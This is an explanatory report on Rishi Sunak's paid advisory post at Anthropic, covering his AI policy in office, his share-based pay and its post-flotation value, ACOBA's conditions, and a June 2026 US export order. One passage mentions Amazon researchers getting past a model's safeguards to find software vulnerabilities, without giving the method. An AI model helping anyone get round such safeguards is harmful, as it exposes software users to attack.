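# Rishi Sunak's appointment as a senior adviser to Anthropic

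## What did Sunak do about AI as prime minister, and what dealings did he have with Anthropic?

Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In that time he hosted the first global summit on AI safety and founded a government institute that tests models from companies such as Anthropic, an American AI developer. In October 2025, while he was still a member of Parliament, it became public that he had taken paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft.

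Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes Claude, a family of large language models (AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions, write and program) that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that can balance a public benefit named in its charter against financial returns. It markets Claude to governments, among others.

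Under the Business Appointment Rules, a former minister must seek advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave that advice until October 2025, when its functions passed to other bodies. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post, ACOBA said the Rules are meant to protect the integrity of the government. It considered whether the job could look like a reward for something Sunak had done in office, and what information and influence he might bring to Anthropic. It attached conditions, including a two-year ban on lobbying the government for the company. The Ministerial Code requires ministers to abide by such advice. ACOBA added that its advice was not an endorsement of the job.

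### Sunak's AI policy in office

Sunak's government set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI*. A white paper describes what a government plans to do, and companies don't have to follow it unless Parliament legislates. Parliament passed no general AI law while Sunak was in office.

On 24 May 2023 Sunak and the science secretary, Chloe Smith, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary steps the companies were considering. Sunak told them that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology, though the government also defended the white paper's "agile" approach. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model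 Taskforce, a new government unit with an initial £100 million, but accepted no obligation that the government could enforce.

Three weeks later, in a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June (UK government, 2023), Sunak announced that the same three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week afterwards, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share. The government later renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" meaning the most advanced models), and the investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. Its job was to build expertise inside government so that officials could evaluate models themselves.

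Sunak gave his fullest account of the policy on 26 October 2023 at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks and fraud. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told listeners not to lose sleep over that last risk, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought the consequences would be so serious that political leaders had to act.

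Sunak wanted the state to learn about AI before legislating on it. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, explaining that he favoured innovation by default and that it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He also argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" on safety, because they were competing to build the best models quickest and because only governments could properly assess threats to national security. For this reason, he announced an AI Safety Institute.

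These arguments conflict. A government tester can test only the models it receives, and Sunak credited the companies with having "trusted the UK with privileged access". If a company withdrew that access, his policy gave the government no legal means of getting it back. But the policy did let officials start testing within months, sooner than a law would have.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries represented issued the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement on the risks and benefits of AI. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* announced that the countries had also agreed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about his company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its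 internal rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it hoped the policy could be a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

The commitments on testing came from a smaller session on the second day, attended by ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or divisions of companies, including Anthropic. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the most advanced models before and after release. Governments would only "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and would follow their own legal frameworks. The participants set no penalty for a developer that declined to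 take part.

Infosecurity Magazine named Anthropic among nine companies that had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before public release. Its list omitted xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had attended the session. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit for Sunak, wrote of an agreement with eight companies, which matches the magazine's list if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The agreement was voluntary at that point, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*, although Sunak told reporters that "binding requirements" would probably be needed.

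Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as the summit closed. The institute made the taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, 2023). Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies planned to release in 2024. The Labour government that followed kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

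When he applied to join Anthropic, Sunak gave ACOBA a list of the technology policies that he had been involved in as prime minister. It had five main items, and only one of them bound companies by law:

| Measure | Date | Force over companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI white paper | March 2023 | None by itself |
| Data Protection and Digital Information Bill | Introduced March 2023 | None; it never became law |
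| AI Safety Summit | November 2023 | Voluntary commitments on testing |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Testing with the companies' consent |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | May 2024 | Binding |

The 2024 act concerns market power and has little to do with AI safety. It allows the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, to impose codes of conduct on very large technology firms. To qualify, a firm must have a worldwide turnover above £25 billion or a UK turnover above £1 billion, as well as entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. In its separate *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) observed that the act could work against Microsoft. On Anthropic, the committee noted more generally that Sunak had introduced policies that people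 could see as "beneficial to a company such as Anthropic, directly or indirectly". The white paper and the voluntary testing scheme fit that description, though they applied equally to Anthropic's competitors.

### His recorded meetings with Anthropic

Sunak told ACOBA that he had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as prime minister. He had met Amodei at a roundtable in May 2023, and might have come across the company at large events such as the summit. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, confirmed there had been no one-to-one meeting and told ACOBA that Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic.

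In the annex to its Microsoft letter, ACOBA reproduced a Cabinet Office list that includes a meeting on 24 April 2023 with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind about "the opportunities and risks of frontier Artificial Intelligence development" and Britain's role in it. Together, the two letters seem to describe two meetings with Anthropic, one in April and one in May.

The Cabinet Office drew its list from the records of ministers' meetings that the government publishes every quarter, so the entry can be checked against the original. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) lists only DeepMind for 24 April, with the same description of the subject. It lists DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together on 24 May, at a "roundtable with leading frontier AI companies". The government therefore recorded one meeting with Anthropic, the one in May. Most likely, whoever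 compiled the annex put the three companies from May beside the date and subject of the April meeting. The annex has at least one other flaw, an entry for 28 March 2024 that gives only the date. Even if the April entry were correct, it would describe a group meeting, so Sunak's statement that he never met Anthropic one-to-one would stand.

Anthropic does not appear in the government's other five quarterly lists from January 2023 to June 2024. Over the same eighteen months, OpenAI appears three times and DeepMind four times, including a telephone call about a possible honour. By this measure, Sunak had less contact with Anthropic than with either of its two main rivals at the May meeting.

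However, these six lists are an incomplete record of the government's contact with Anthropic. They do not cover Sunak's first two months in office or his last few days. They also omit the summit session on testing that Anthropic took part in on 2 November 2023, though they include a meeting with Tesla, SpaceX and X Corp that day. The lists cover only the prime minister's own meetings, so they would not show Anthropic's dealings with officials and the taskforce. Those officials and the taskforce were responsible for arranging the access to its models that Anthropic had promised the government.

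### What Anthropic has at stake in Britain

ACOBA considered that Anthropic had "a significant interest in UK government policy", at a time of intense lobbying over how to regulate AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already investigated the company's partnerships with Google and Amazon, and concluded that neither qualified as a merger situation under the relevant law.

Anthropic's main agreements with the British government all came after Sunak left office. The first was a memorandum of understanding, which Amodei and Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, signed on 13 February 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online, and to continue joint research with the AI Security Institute on the capabilities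 and security risks of AI systems. They listed other areas to explore, including scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The memorandum gave Anthropic a working relationship with the department responsible for AI policy. It is voluntary and not legally binding, awarded the company no contract, and leaves future procurement decisions open.

On 30 July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Anthropic was one of the backers, along with Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several research funders. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at more than £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each, but did not give Anthropic's share. The institute has since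 announced the first 60 grants and raised total support to £27 million. Anthropic's interest is less plainly commercial, since the grants go to outside researchers, but backing the fund makes the company a partner of the institute that tests its models.

The agreement on a GOV.UK assistant is the closest to an ordinary supply of technology. The government announced it in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* on 27 January 2026, less than four months after Sunak's appointment became public. Anthropic would help build and pilot an optional assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Officials expected the pilot to begin later in 2026. Anthropic described the assistant, which runs on Claude, as one of the first major outcomes of the 2025 memorandum. Anthropic's engineers would work alongside civil servants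 at the Government Digital Service so that the government could eventually maintain the system without the company. Neither Anthropic nor the government gave a price when they announced the work.

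## What is the job, and what is he paid for it?

Sunak told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) that Anthropic approached him about the job after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition in November 2024. ACOBA did not publish the date of the approach or who made it. It published its letters about the Anthropic and Microsoft jobs on 9 October 2025, the day the appointments became public.

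### The role

Sunak described the Anthropic post to ACOBA as part-time work with the company's senior leadership. He would give them a high-level view of economic and geopolitical trends and their effects on technology and society. The role would be internal, "akin to operating as an internal think tank". He would not advise on specific UK policy matters or have any contact with the UK government. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other senior staff would handle its dealings with the government.

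It is unclear whether some subjects fit that description. For instance, how governments around the world are likely to regulate AI is a geopolitical question that also concerns Britain.

Sunak said his professional background, rather than his time in office, suited him to the job. He had worked in financial services for 14 years, dealing with and investing in technology companies, and had an MBA from Stanford University in Silicon Valley. He also cited his understanding of geopolitical and economic trends, much of which he must have gained as chancellor and prime minister. ACOBA thought people were likely to see him as having "privileged insight" from his dealings with the industry in office. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025) that politicians like Sunak can offer technology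 companies a useful perspective on geopolitics, economics and strategy. He added that the job came with restrictions because a number of things could go wrong.

Sunak announced both jobs on LinkedIn, where he called Anthropic "one of the most exciting AI frontier labs" and credited Microsoft with decades of productivity improvements. He predicted that AI's effects would be as profound as those of the industrial revolution and that people would feel them sooner. He wanted to help the two companies make sure the change improved people's lives.

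Sunak's job at Microsoft also consists of advice on economic and geopolitical trends and excludes UK policy. Unlike the Anthropic job, it includes public work, as he agreed to speak at Microsoft's annual summit.

### The pay he declared

MPs must declare their outside earnings in the public Register of Members' Financial Interests. UK Parliament (2025) published Sunak's entry for the Anthropic job on 29 October 2025, with a start date of 9 October but no figure for pay. UK Parliament (2026) published that figure in January, in an entry for 3,547 Anthropic shares. It did not publish the Microsoft figure until August, in an entry for a payment in money for services over the whole contract (UK Parliament, 2026).

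| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Period of pay | 26 September 2025 to 26 September 2026 | 9 October 2025 to 9 October 2026 |
| Form of pay | 3,547 shares | Money |
| Declared value | £373,000 | £741,735 |
| Estimated hours | 70 | 96 |
| Value per hour | About £5,330 | About £7,730 |
| Date of publication | 9 January 2026 | 5 August 2026 |

Each hourly rate is the declared value divided by the declared hours. Sunak described both sets of hours as estimates, and they come to about six a month for Anthropic and eight for Microsoft.

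The period covered by the shares begins 13 days before the declared start of the job, and Sunak's entries do not explain the gap. He may have signed the contract in September and waited for the announcement before starting work, or he may have given the announcement date as his start date.

The Anthropic entry has also changed since it first appeared. TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* shows that the edition of 19 January 2026 described the payment as monthly. The current entry lists it as "Yearly". A reader of the first version could have thought £373,000 was one month's pay, although the description beside it made clear that the 3,547 shares were the total for the year. "Monthly" may have referred to how often he received the shares.

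The declared value of the Anthropic award was modest compared with Sunak's other earnings. He received about £345,000 for two speeches in May 2025, to an investment firm and a South Korean media company, which took six and a half hours' work, according to UK Parliament's May 2026 copy of his entry. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, which took him on as a senior adviser in July 2025, paid him almost £1.1 million for his first six months.

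### Why shares differ from a salary

Microsoft pays Sunak a fixed sum, regardless of how the company performs. Anthropic instead promised him a number of shares and released them in stages over the year, a process known as vesting. The value of each share depended on what investors thought Anthropic was worth, so the same 70 hours of work would earn him more if the company grew, and the award could have become worthless if it failed.

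Sunak valued all 3,547 shares at about £105 each, the private market price when the contract began. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors at a valuation of $183 billion. Using the starting price is a reasonable way to value the award, but it leaves out any later rise in the share price, including any before he had received all the shares.

Payment in shares also gave Sunak an interest in raising Anthropic's value. An adviser waiting for shares to vest gains from anything that makes the company more valuable, including government decisions in its favour, whereas one on a fixed fee wants the client to stay in business and renew the contract. Giving the shares away passes the whole gain to the recipient.

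ACOBA's published letter refers only to "payment(s)" and does not mention shares. The committee may have known about the shares and left them out. The public did not learn how Anthropic was paying Sunak until January 2026, three months after learning that he had the job.

### The flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, with trading on the Nasdaq exchange due to begin the next day. Because the company had split its shares two months earlier, multiplying Sunak's 3,547 shares by $83 wrongly gives about $294,000, which would mean that the award had lost value while Anthropic's valuation multiplied.

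In a share split, a company replaces each existing share with several smaller ones, leaving the value of everyone's holding unchanged. Anthropic carried out a ten-for-one split of its Class A and Class N shares on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese newswire item that cites the company. Sunak declared his 3,547 shares eight months before that, so they correspond to 35,470 shares today:

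35,470 × $83 = about $2.94 million

At an exchange rate of $1.25 to $1.40 to the pound, the award had become worth between £2.1 million and £2.4 million, about six times the value Sunak declared. That is about $42,000 for each of his 70 hours. The award's declared value was half of Microsoft's payment, but its new value was roughly three times that payment.

The sum assumes that Sunak received the whole award, that his shares belonged to one of the two classes Anthropic split, that the company adjusted any shares he had not yet received, and that there was no other split after September 2025. The total number of Anthropic shares supports the last assumption. At about £105 a share, a valuation of $183 billion implies roughly 1.3 billion shares in September 2025. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total in June 2026, to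 a fund for charitable giving, which implies about 17 billion shares after the split. A tenfold split explains most of the increase, and newly issued shares could explain the rest.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which made 35,470 of them worth about $3.45 million. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, and the same number of shares was worth about $3.11 million.

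Whoever holds the shares may not be able to sell them for that much yet. Canelakes reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the flotation before selling, which would be until the middle of May 2027 at the latest. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares during that time. Whether the restriction on selling applies to Sunak's award depends on its terms and on whether he had already passed the shares on.

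A Goldman Sachs investment fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 fundraising, and the bank helped handle the flotation. Sunak's declared work for Goldman Sachs therefore overlapped with its investment in Anthropic, although there is no sign that he advised the bank on it.

### The donation

Sunak told ACOBA that he would donate his pay from Anthropic to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife, Akshata Murty, set up in March 2025. It works to improve numeracy in Britain among children struggling at school, families who lack confidence with numbers and adults who never mastered basic maths. He made the same promise on LinkedIn about both jobs.

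In the Register, he marked both payments as donated, but gave the recipient only as "Charity". MPs need to name the recipient only if they choose "Other" as the type, so the missing name is little reason to think he was being evasive. The entries are consistent with what he told ACOBA, but they do not confirm that The Richmond Project received anything.

They also don't show whether a payment has been donated yet, because an MP ticks the same box for a payment already donated and for one he intends to donate. Goldman Sachs paid the charity directly. For Anthropic and Microsoft, Sunak chose the option under which the MP passes the donation on himself, so the Anthropic shares should have gone to him first.

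The timing of his gift matters much more with shares than it would with money. If he handed over the shares as they vested and the charity kept them, the charity now owns something worth about $3 million. If he or the charity sold them before the flotation, the proceeds were probably much smaller. If he still holds them, he has yet to make the gift, and its value changes daily. His May 2026 entry listed no Anthropic shares under the separate heading for shareholdings, and TheyWorkForYou records no such addition up to the 13 July edition. That suggests he was not keeping them as an investment, but it does not prove that the charity had them.

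The best check would be The Richmond Project's annual accounts. Because the Charity Commission regulates the charity, the accounts should show how much it received in donations, though they may not separate Anthropic's shares from Sunak's other gifts. He has also marked his pay from Goldman Sachs and *The Sunday Times* as going to charity, but his entries for paid speeches have no such note.

### Whether the contracts continued

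The declared pay periods ended on 26 September 2026 for Anthropic and 9 October 2026 for Microsoft, and it is unclear whether Sunak still works for either company. His original entry for the Anthropic job gives no end date, but he did not mark the agreement as running until further notice. He was still taking on other paid work that autumn. OpenRealm's *Rishi Sunak*, a later copy of his declarations, lists two speaking fees, totalling about £305,000, that he received on 2 October 2026.

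If Anthropic renewed his contract, it could have offered him a broader role, because ACOBA's two-year conditions had expired by then. It could also have paid him in publicly traded shares, which would make the award easier to value. ACOBA had told him to report any plan to extend or change the job, because he might need to apply again.

### What he has said about AI since

Sunak has continued to speak publicly about AI while advising the companies that sell it. In March 2026 he addressed chief executives at a Goldman Sachs conference for small businesses in Birmingham. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he called speed of adoption "everything" and warned that firms without a plan for using AI risked being left behind. He said AI would have twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution in half the time, and called that estimate conservative. He also believed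 it could give people everywhere access to the best health care and education.

He told the audience that "my work with the two technology companies" had left him more convinced of how much AI would change, and how quickly. But in the remarks Ahmed quoted, he did not name the companies or mention that one of them was paying him in shares.

His practical advice was more cautious. Sunak said the biggest mistake he saw was businesses choosing the technology first and then looking for a use for it. He suggested they start with tasks that frustrated employees or slowed the company down. He also wanted company leaders to take responsibility for AI instead of leaving it to the IT department. Faster adoption would help Anthropic and Microsoft, but also their competitors. A business that followed his advice might decide it needed less AI than a salesman would suggest.

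Sunak put less emphasis on the dangers of AI than he had in his Royal Society speech, at least partly because his audience was small-business owners who had come to learn how to use the technology. He had also been optimistic about AI before.

He also became a columnist for *The Sunday Times* twelve days after he started at Anthropic. The paper pays him £28,500 a quarter for an estimated five hours a week. The agreement runs until October 2027, a year after the declared pay periods for both technology jobs end.

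Ahmed also wrote that the Labour government was "regularly in touch" with Sunak, but did not say what they discussed. Sunak is an MP and a former prime minister, so ministers have reasons to talk to him that are unrelated to Anthropic. He promised ACOBA that the Anthropic role itself would involve no contact with the government.

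## What did the watchdog forbid, for how long, and could it enforce its advice?

ACOBA counted Sunak's promise to have no contact with the government in his favour, but it also attached five conditions to the Anthropic job and almost identical ones to the Microsoft job. ACOBA's page *Sunak, Rishi*, which lists its advice to him, dates the Anthropic letter to September 2025 and the Microsoft letter to October. By then the committee had advised him on five other posts.

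### How ACOBA judged the risks

ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for past favours, because Sunak had held no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about the company in particular. The test is fairly narrow, because a policy that helped every AI developer equally would pass it. ACOBA did treat such industry-wide policies as evidence of how close he had been to the industry.

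ACOBA was less sure about inside information. A prime minister sees sensitive material on nearly everything the government does. But Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed, and AI had moved on. He pointed out that Labour had since announced its own AI plan and a cyber security bill. The Cabinet Office could not identify anything he knew that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. ACOBA accepted that these points reduced the risk, but thought it would be hard to show that everything he had learned was out of date. His knowledge of particular models was probably worth little by then, though what he knew about how officials and allied governments approach security may have stayed useful for longer.

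ACOBA saw "a reasonable concern" that the appointment could seem to give Anthropic unfair access to government, especially while governments were debating how to regulate AI. Sunak had said he would not lobby, and the committee did not suggest otherwise. But it thought no safeguard could stop any approach he made to the government for Anthropic, even for an innocent reason, from looking like lobbying.

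The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reasoned in much the same way in the Microsoft case, which involved far more public money. Microsoft is a "strategic supplier" of the government, and ACOBA put spending under its latest agreement, signed in October 2024, at about £9 billion over five years. (Elsewhere in its letter, ACOBA gave £1.4 billion a year, which would total £7 billion.) It therefore named commercial contracts, as well as policy, among Microsoft's interests in the government. For Anthropic, it listed a non-binding memorandum and a joint research project, but mentioned no supply contracts. As prime minister, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion investment by Microsoft in Britain.

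Even so, ACOBA imposed nearly the same conditions on both jobs. It wrote in the Microsoft letter that the main risk came from Sunak's former role as prime minister, which would explain why the size of the company's government business made so little difference.

### The five conditions

ACOBA set these conditions on the Anthropic job:

1. Sunak must not disclose privileged information or use it to benefit himself or Anthropic. This means official information that he had through office and that the government has not made public.
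2. He must not lobby the UK government or its arm's length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) for Anthropic. Nor may he use his government contacts to influence policy, secure funding or otherwise give the company an unfair advantage.
3. He must not advise Anthropic on any bid or contract with the UK government, or on one relating directly to the government's work.
4. He must advise only on strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and only where this does not conflict with his time as prime minister.
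5. He must not initiate any engagement with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf.

The ban on using privileged information has no end date. The other four conditions ran for two years from Sunak's last day in office, 5 July 2024, and ended on 5 July 2026. Because the two years began when he left office rather than when he took the job, these conditions applied for only about nine months after the job became public. His declared year of pay from Anthropic ran until 26 September 2026, nearly twelve weeks after the four conditions ended.

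The bans on lobbying and on initiating contact also covered Anthropic's partners and clients, so Sunak could not approach the government on behalf of Amazon, for example, to help Anthropic. Until 5 July, the ban on contract advice would have covered Anthropic's work on the GOV.UK assistant. After that, he could advise the company on it.

The limit on subjects was harder to apply. It ruled out advice on matters that were not yet public, and on public ones where his part in making the policy would create a conflict. Sunak could presumably tell Anthropic how a trade dispute between the United States and China might affect its supply of chips. He could hardly advise it on dealing with the AI Security Institute, which he founded and which tests its models. Many subjects fell between those two examples, and he and Anthropic had to judge for themselves which ones the condition allowed.

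On this point ACOBA went further than the Cabinet Office, which had proposed a ban only on matters the government had not yet decided or made public. The Cabinet Office had also wanted to stop Sunak from advising clients or investors with whom he had had material dealings as prime minister, but ACOBA did not make that a separate condition.

Anthropic agreed in writing to comply. It promised to keep Sunak's work separate from any lobbying, limit his advice to the permitted subjects and keep him from initiating contact with the government. It also told ACOBA that it had set up internal procedures to ensure this. ACOBA did not describe the procedures in its letter, so it is unclear whether they went beyond an instruction to staff.

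The bans on lobbying and contact covered only the UK government, so Sunak could advise Anthropic on how to deal with officials in Washington, Brussels or Delhi. He could also approach foreign officials himself, provided he used no privileged information, though he had told ACOBA that the role was internal. If a British minister contacted him first, he could reply, as long as he did not then argue Anthropic's case. The Rules define lobbying as communication with government, which does not obviously include a newspaper column or a speech to business leaders.

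### The American restrictions of June 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government illustrates what the conditions covered. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a few trusted organisations to defend against cyber-attacks.

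On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

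The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said other publicly available models could find the same flaws.

*Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) reported that Sunak was among those who lost access. This is plausible, since Anthropic had switched the models off for all its customers and the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. But "banned" is misleading, as the order did not single him out.

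Downing Street spent several days lobbying Washington for a British exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Both City AM and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quoted a source who had told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The German broadcaster DW also reported that Britain had asked and the Americans had refused. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation closely, but she did not mention an exemption, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official record.

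In the end Britain did not need one. The US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users around the world got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including some abroad.

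### Could Sunak have raised it with a minister?

There is no sign that Sunak spoke to any minister about the restrictions. But suppose he had wanted to phone one on 15 June to ask the government to press harder in Washington.

If he had done so for Anthropic, he would have broken two conditions, one by initiating contact on the company's behalf and the other by trying to influence a government decision in its interests. He would have broken them even though ministers already wanted the same outcome, because the Rules define lobbying by its purpose, whether or not the listener needs persuading.

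It is less clear what would have happened if he had called as a constituency MP, on behalf of local businesses that had lost a tool they relied on. The ban on initiating contact applied only to contact on Anthropic's behalf. But the definition of lobbying also covers a former minister's own interests. Sunak was nine months into a year for which Anthropic was paying him in shares, so it would have been safer for another MP to call.

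He also had to be careful about what he told Anthropic. In the Lords debate on 16 June, one member asked the government to give the AI Security Institute a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister did not agree, and said the government would keep relying on existing regulators for each sector. Such a power would directly affect Anthropic, though the company had said in its statement on the US order that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Because Sunak had founded the institute on a voluntary basis, advising Anthropic on how to respond to the proposal would very likely have breached the limit on the subjects he could advise on.

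ACOBA's conditions would not have stopped him from calling American officials, who were the people with the power to lift the restrictions.

If the restrictions had lasted into August, ACOBA's conditions would no longer have prevented Sunak from calling a British minister for Anthropic either. But the House of Commons Code of Conduct bans MPs from paid lobbying, as ACOBA reminded him in its letter, and that ban applies to him for as long as he is an MP. In August he was still within his declared year of pay, so asking a minister for help that would benefit Anthropic would have looked very much like paid lobbying. His promise to give the pay to charity probably makes no difference, because Anthropic was still paying for his services.

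Whether the ban on MPs applies to Sunak after 26 September depends on whether Anthropic renewed his contract and on how the Code treats an MP who has recently stopped receiving money from a company. MPs can ask the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards for advice on this. The ban would no longer apply to Sunak if he left the Commons.

Anthropic and the British government still had matters to discuss after July. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described a Financial Times report that the company had not let the AI Security Institute test the model before release. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. By then, ACOBA's conditions no longer barred Sunak from advising the company on its relations with the institute, as long as he did not use privileged information.

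### ACOBA's powers and its closure

ACOBA could not have punished Sunak if he had ignored its advice. The Ministerial Code required former ministers to follow the advice, but the committee could not fine them or stop them from taking a job. Former ministers also had no government job from which a prime minister could dismiss them for breaking the Code. ACOBA could publish its advice, which let journalists and other MPs compare a former minister's conduct with the conditions. Civil Service World's *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission* noted that critics had long called the committee "toothless".

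By contrast, the House of Commons can suspend an MP who breaks its Code of Conduct. The Code's ban on paid lobbying therefore carried a more serious penalty for Sunak than any of ACOBA's conditions, and it did not expire in July 2026.

The government had announced in July 2025 that it would abolish ACOBA, and the handover took place on 13 October, four days after the committee published Sunak's letters. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, explained the new arrangements in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, took over advising former ministers. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, took over advising the most senior officials and special advisers.

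The government also added a financial sanction, under which it would ask former ministers who seriously broke the Rules to repay their severance pay, worth three months of a ministerial salary. That would be a small sum for Sunak compared with his award of Anthropic shares, and it is unclear whether the government could have applied the sanction to someone who left office in 2024. Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, was one of the six members who considered his application. On her final day she wrote to MPs and the head of the Cabinet Office that the reforms needed to go further, as Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* (2025) reported.

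It is also unclear who was responsible for the advice that ACOBA had already given. Magnus had no role in issuing it, according to the government's *Advice issued under the Business Appointment Rules for Ministers*. Under the version of the Ministerial Code quoted in *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025), former ministers must abide by the independent adviser's advice, but Sunak's came from ACOBA. However, Magnus is responsible for administering the Rules for all former UK ministers under the official guidance, *Business Appointment Rules* (2025). Until 5 July 2026, he was therefore the person most likely to deal with a complaint about Sunak or a request to change the job. After that date Sunak no longer had to seek advice on new work, so he could have agreed new terms with Anthropic in September without consulting Magnus.

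## Does the appointment give Anthropic undue influence over UK policy?

There is no public evidence that Sunak has changed a British policy in Anthropic's favour. Most of the criticism concerns effects that are harder to observe, such as how the prospect of a similar job might sway serving ministers.

### Do future jobs influence ministers?

A minister who hopes to work in technology later has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry. In *We don't know what to do with Rishi Sunak*, Cunliffe (2025) thought it more relevant to ask whether Sunak had governed with his job prospects in mind than whether he would now lobby. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* raised the same worry about politicians in general, but acknowledged that such jobs are not necessarily improper and that their combined effect is hard to measure.

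ACOBA found no suggestion that Sunak had done anything in office in expectation of the Anthropic job. The timing also supports this, since his government published its AI white paper in March 2023, two months before his only recorded meeting with Anthropic.

The absence of any decision specific to Anthropic is weaker evidence, because a minister who wanted a job in AI could not know which company would eventually hire him. He would have more reason to favour the whole industry, and Sunak's reluctance to regulate did suit the industry. But he also warned publicly about the dangers of its products and set up a government body to look for them. Those actions would be unlikely to win favour with most technology companies, though they might with Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety.

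Cunliffe doubted that money had influenced Sunak, because his wife is a billionaire and he was giving the pay away. Cunliffe found it far more plausible that he had promoted AI because it fascinated him. His wealth is the stronger financial reason, because he promised the donation only after he had left office. Neither reason would apply to a minister who needed the money.

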